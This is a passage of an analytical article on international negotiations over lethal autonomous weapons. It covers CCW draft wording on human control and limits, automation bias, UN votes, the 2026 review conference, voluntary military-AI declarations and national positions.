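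Suppose the captain launches her drone at six in the evening, set to attack any van that people load at the brickworks before midnight. She has exercised indirect control by choosing the place, the hours and the type of target. At ten, a bus full of children breaks down outside the gate. Norway argued that a decision made before launch isn't always enough, because the law requires attackers to take constant care and to reassess when circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon is operating, so the captain would need some way to call the drone back.

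Singapore thought that Ireland's wording implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that the wording required less than they feared. If the law requires a new judgment at ten o'clock, for example, a captain must be able to apply it then, but she doesn't have to control the weapon continuously.

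Israel wanted to delete the requirement that people determine, from the expected effects, that an attack will be lawful. It argued that the law of war requires a lawful result but doesn't require a human to make the determination. Israel's version would require the weapon's use to comply with the law, with people exercising control directly or indirectly. Under it, a well-tested program could apparently assess the risk to the children on the bus, as long as its assessment was right.

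The group also debated word order at length. In den Bosch's new draft changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone has to control the weapon continuously. Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs. Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is called human, readers might conclude that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words.

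The final report kept the new order. The order probably matters less than the argument suggests, because a government can favour the stronger phrase and still oppose the limits that would give it meaning. China called human control a core element and preferred the original wording, but wanted to delete limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates and over how large an area.

### Limits, and a clause on automation bias

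The December draft listed several measures for keeping weapons under control. Armies would limit the types of targets a weapon could attack on its own, the time and area in which it could attack them, and the number of attacks. They would also make sure that the weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission, and that it could be deactivated in time or would disable itself.

Governments disagreed about whether they would have to take all of these measures. The ICRC's delegate called them a minimum and pointed out that they set no maximum area or flying time. Australia, Canada and Israel treated them as tools that an army may need in some circumstances and not in others. Norway, which wanted strong rules, called In den Bosch's wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording helps diplomats finish a document, but military lawyers still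 have to tell commanders whether they may send a drone.

The limit on the number of attacks is the part of the draft closest to the worry about volume in Gaza. If a group of drones could make only three attacks before someone had to authorise more, that would limit the damage a software error could do before a person looked at the results. In den Bosch removed the reference from his September draft. Nigeria, Norway, the ICRC and others asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway conceded that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covers the number of attacks, but argued that commanders need concrete guidance.

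The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A brickworks, by contrast, is a military target only while the enemy uses it for fighting. The rule would have kept autonomous weapons away from Anton's van, since a machine that detects crates can't easily determine how anyone will use them. It would also have ruled out many of the buildings that armies now attack, which helps explain why agreement on it is hard to reach.

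Under the draft, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Diplomatic texts rarely name a psychological problem, but this clause doesn't name a remedy. A state could arguably comply by teaching its operators to recognise both kinds of error, as Skitka did with her students, or by showing them one slide about the problem. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete an introductory phrase that set this part of the text apart from states' legal obligations.

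The clause also leaves out the people most exposed to automation bias, those who review recommendations, because their software falls outside the definition. It wouldn't help an officer like B., whose job was to approve names. With autonomous weapons, the bias can affect a commander who trusts a drone too much to ask where it shouldn't go, or a supervisor who sees the bus and assumes the drone has seen it too. Mexico said after the session that it would have liked firmer provisions on preventing bias.

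### From the General Assembly to the November conference

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It passed further resolutions by 166 to 3 in 2024, with 15 abstentions, and by 164 to 6 in 2025, with 7 abstentions. Russia voted against all three, and India voted against the first. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

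These resolutions asked for reports and consultations, and the third urged the CCW states to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations. They don't oblige any state to change a weapon, but the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the aim of that year's resolution unacceptable. Russia says that discussing the subject anywhere but the CCW, where it has a veto, is counterproductive.

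Fewer states support a treaty than those majorities suggest, though support has grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement that 42 states made at the expert group in September 2025. By August 2026, more than 70 said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). These included 66 of the CCW's 128 members, just over half. In November, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. The counts measure slightly different things, so they are better evidence that support has grown than of how fast it has grown.

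The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch called the result monumental. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as those to predictability and explainability. France said the subjects that still needed work included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The United States and China had both raised concerns about that provision.

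Human Rights Watch also says that the text now covers only the law of war and no longer all international law. That reading may be too pessimistic. In den Bosch and Brazil described the agreed wording as "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States proposed that phrase, Norway thought it would include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, says that an all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist.

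The conference settled for asking the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

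Thöni has a point, because the old mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. But a government that opposes binding rules now has two chances to block them, first by weakening the draft and then by refusing to make it a treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The CCW did add a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after wars.

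Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the states that object. Other governments banned landmines and cluster munitions that way, without the United States, Russia or China. Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them elsewhere. Panama, however, doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth the cost, and proposed cutting the meetings from ten days a year to five if the group received no mandate to negotiate.

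### Voluntary promises on all military AI

Some voluntary agreements are broad enough to cover decision-support systems. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration covers military AI in general, and its description of AI includes machines that generate recommendations, though it doesn't mention decision-support systems by name.

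States that endorse it say senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, and armies should test their systems and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. They also say armies should train anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This training provision addresses the problems in Gaza and Iran more directly than anything in the CCW draft. An army that gave reviewers 20 seconds for each target would struggle to show that it took the training seriously.

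But the declaration is not legally binding, so a government that endorsed it could cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm without breaking any law. It also sets no minimum time for a review, provides for no inspections and gives the victims of a strike nobody to complain to.

A series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has produced similar promises. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that called for appropriate human involvement in the use of force, but China declined to endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these documents is binding.

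### Debates in China, Japan and Ukraine

Official speeches in Geneva reveal little about the debate within each country. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. American critics have many of the same concerns, but the Chinese experts often treat them as obstacles to using AI effectively. Articles in military journals can't show what the army does in practice, and their writers are limited in what they can criticise.

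Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. It also said that autonomous functions under human involvement could reduce human error and save labour, which matters to armed forces that struggle to recruit. The government accepts a good deal of autonomy in weapons as long as people remain involved, so the Japanese survey respondents who cited the pacifist constitution were objecting to more than their government does.

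Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel and co-founder of the drone group Aerorozvidka, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that Ukraine's military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. "We have not crossed this line yet", he said, adding that he didn't know what would happen in the future and that people can't process information as quickly as machines. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step.

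Ukraine's diplomats sound more cautious than Fedorov did. In September 2026 they supported requiring people to judge an attack by its expected effects, and compared this to the "reasonable military commander" standard used by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They also opposed removing the description of control from the text, arguing that "certain actors" could exploit its absence. A drone that keeps following a target after jamming cuts its radio link could meet the requirement Ukraine supported if a person chose the target carefully. It would be less likely to meet Ireland's, because nobody could call it back.

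### Why governments disagree

The threats governments face are a poor guide to the rules they will accept on autonomous weapons, though they may explain why governments want them. Governments under threat have a reason to resist limits. India told the September meeting that states live in different security realities, and Singapore gave the example of an attack seconds away. But India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed rivals, and India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology, while Pakistan supported the Irish and Norwegian wording and wanted the limits to be mandatory. Ukraine, which faces Russian drones every day, supported more human judgment than Israel did.

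Governments' legal obligations don't fully explain their positions either. Russia and Israel say that existing law is sufficient, while treaty supporters say that it was written without machines like these in mind. Turkey, which rejects a treaty, stressed that it hasn't joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Pakistan hasn't joined it either. Britain and Norway have, and both cited its Article 57 in the same debate. Britain used it to stress judgments about an attack's expected effects, and Norway used it to argue that those judgments may need revising after launch. If two allies can read one article so differently, governments probably use the law more often to defend their positions than to choose them.

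Alliances explain some of the wording. Britain, Canada and Australia were willing to accept the American phrase about law applicable in armed conflict. But NATO members are sharply divided over the treaty. Belgium is one of the seven countries leading the campaign for binding rules, while Turkey doesn't want the group's work to be even a step towards them.

The opposition is more closely linked to the weapons industry. Israel makes the Harpy, Turkey makes the Kargu-2, and Russia is using experimental AI drones in Ukraine. Turkey said openly that nothing in the report should restrict industrial activities or force anyone to share source code. Russia told the meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war. In an April speech to another UN body, *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, Vorontsov (2026) likewise said that new technology could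 help armies comply with the law, but acknowledged that it also creates risks.

France is an exception to this explanation, since it has a large arms industry but would accept negotiations. Countries with big arms industries also tend to have powerful armies and dangerous enemies, so a comparison of 11 governments can't separate the effects of these three factors. It also isn't clear how many of the more flexible governments would sign a strict treaty. As long as Russia blocks one, France and China can say they are open to the next step without deciding which of their own weapons they would give up.
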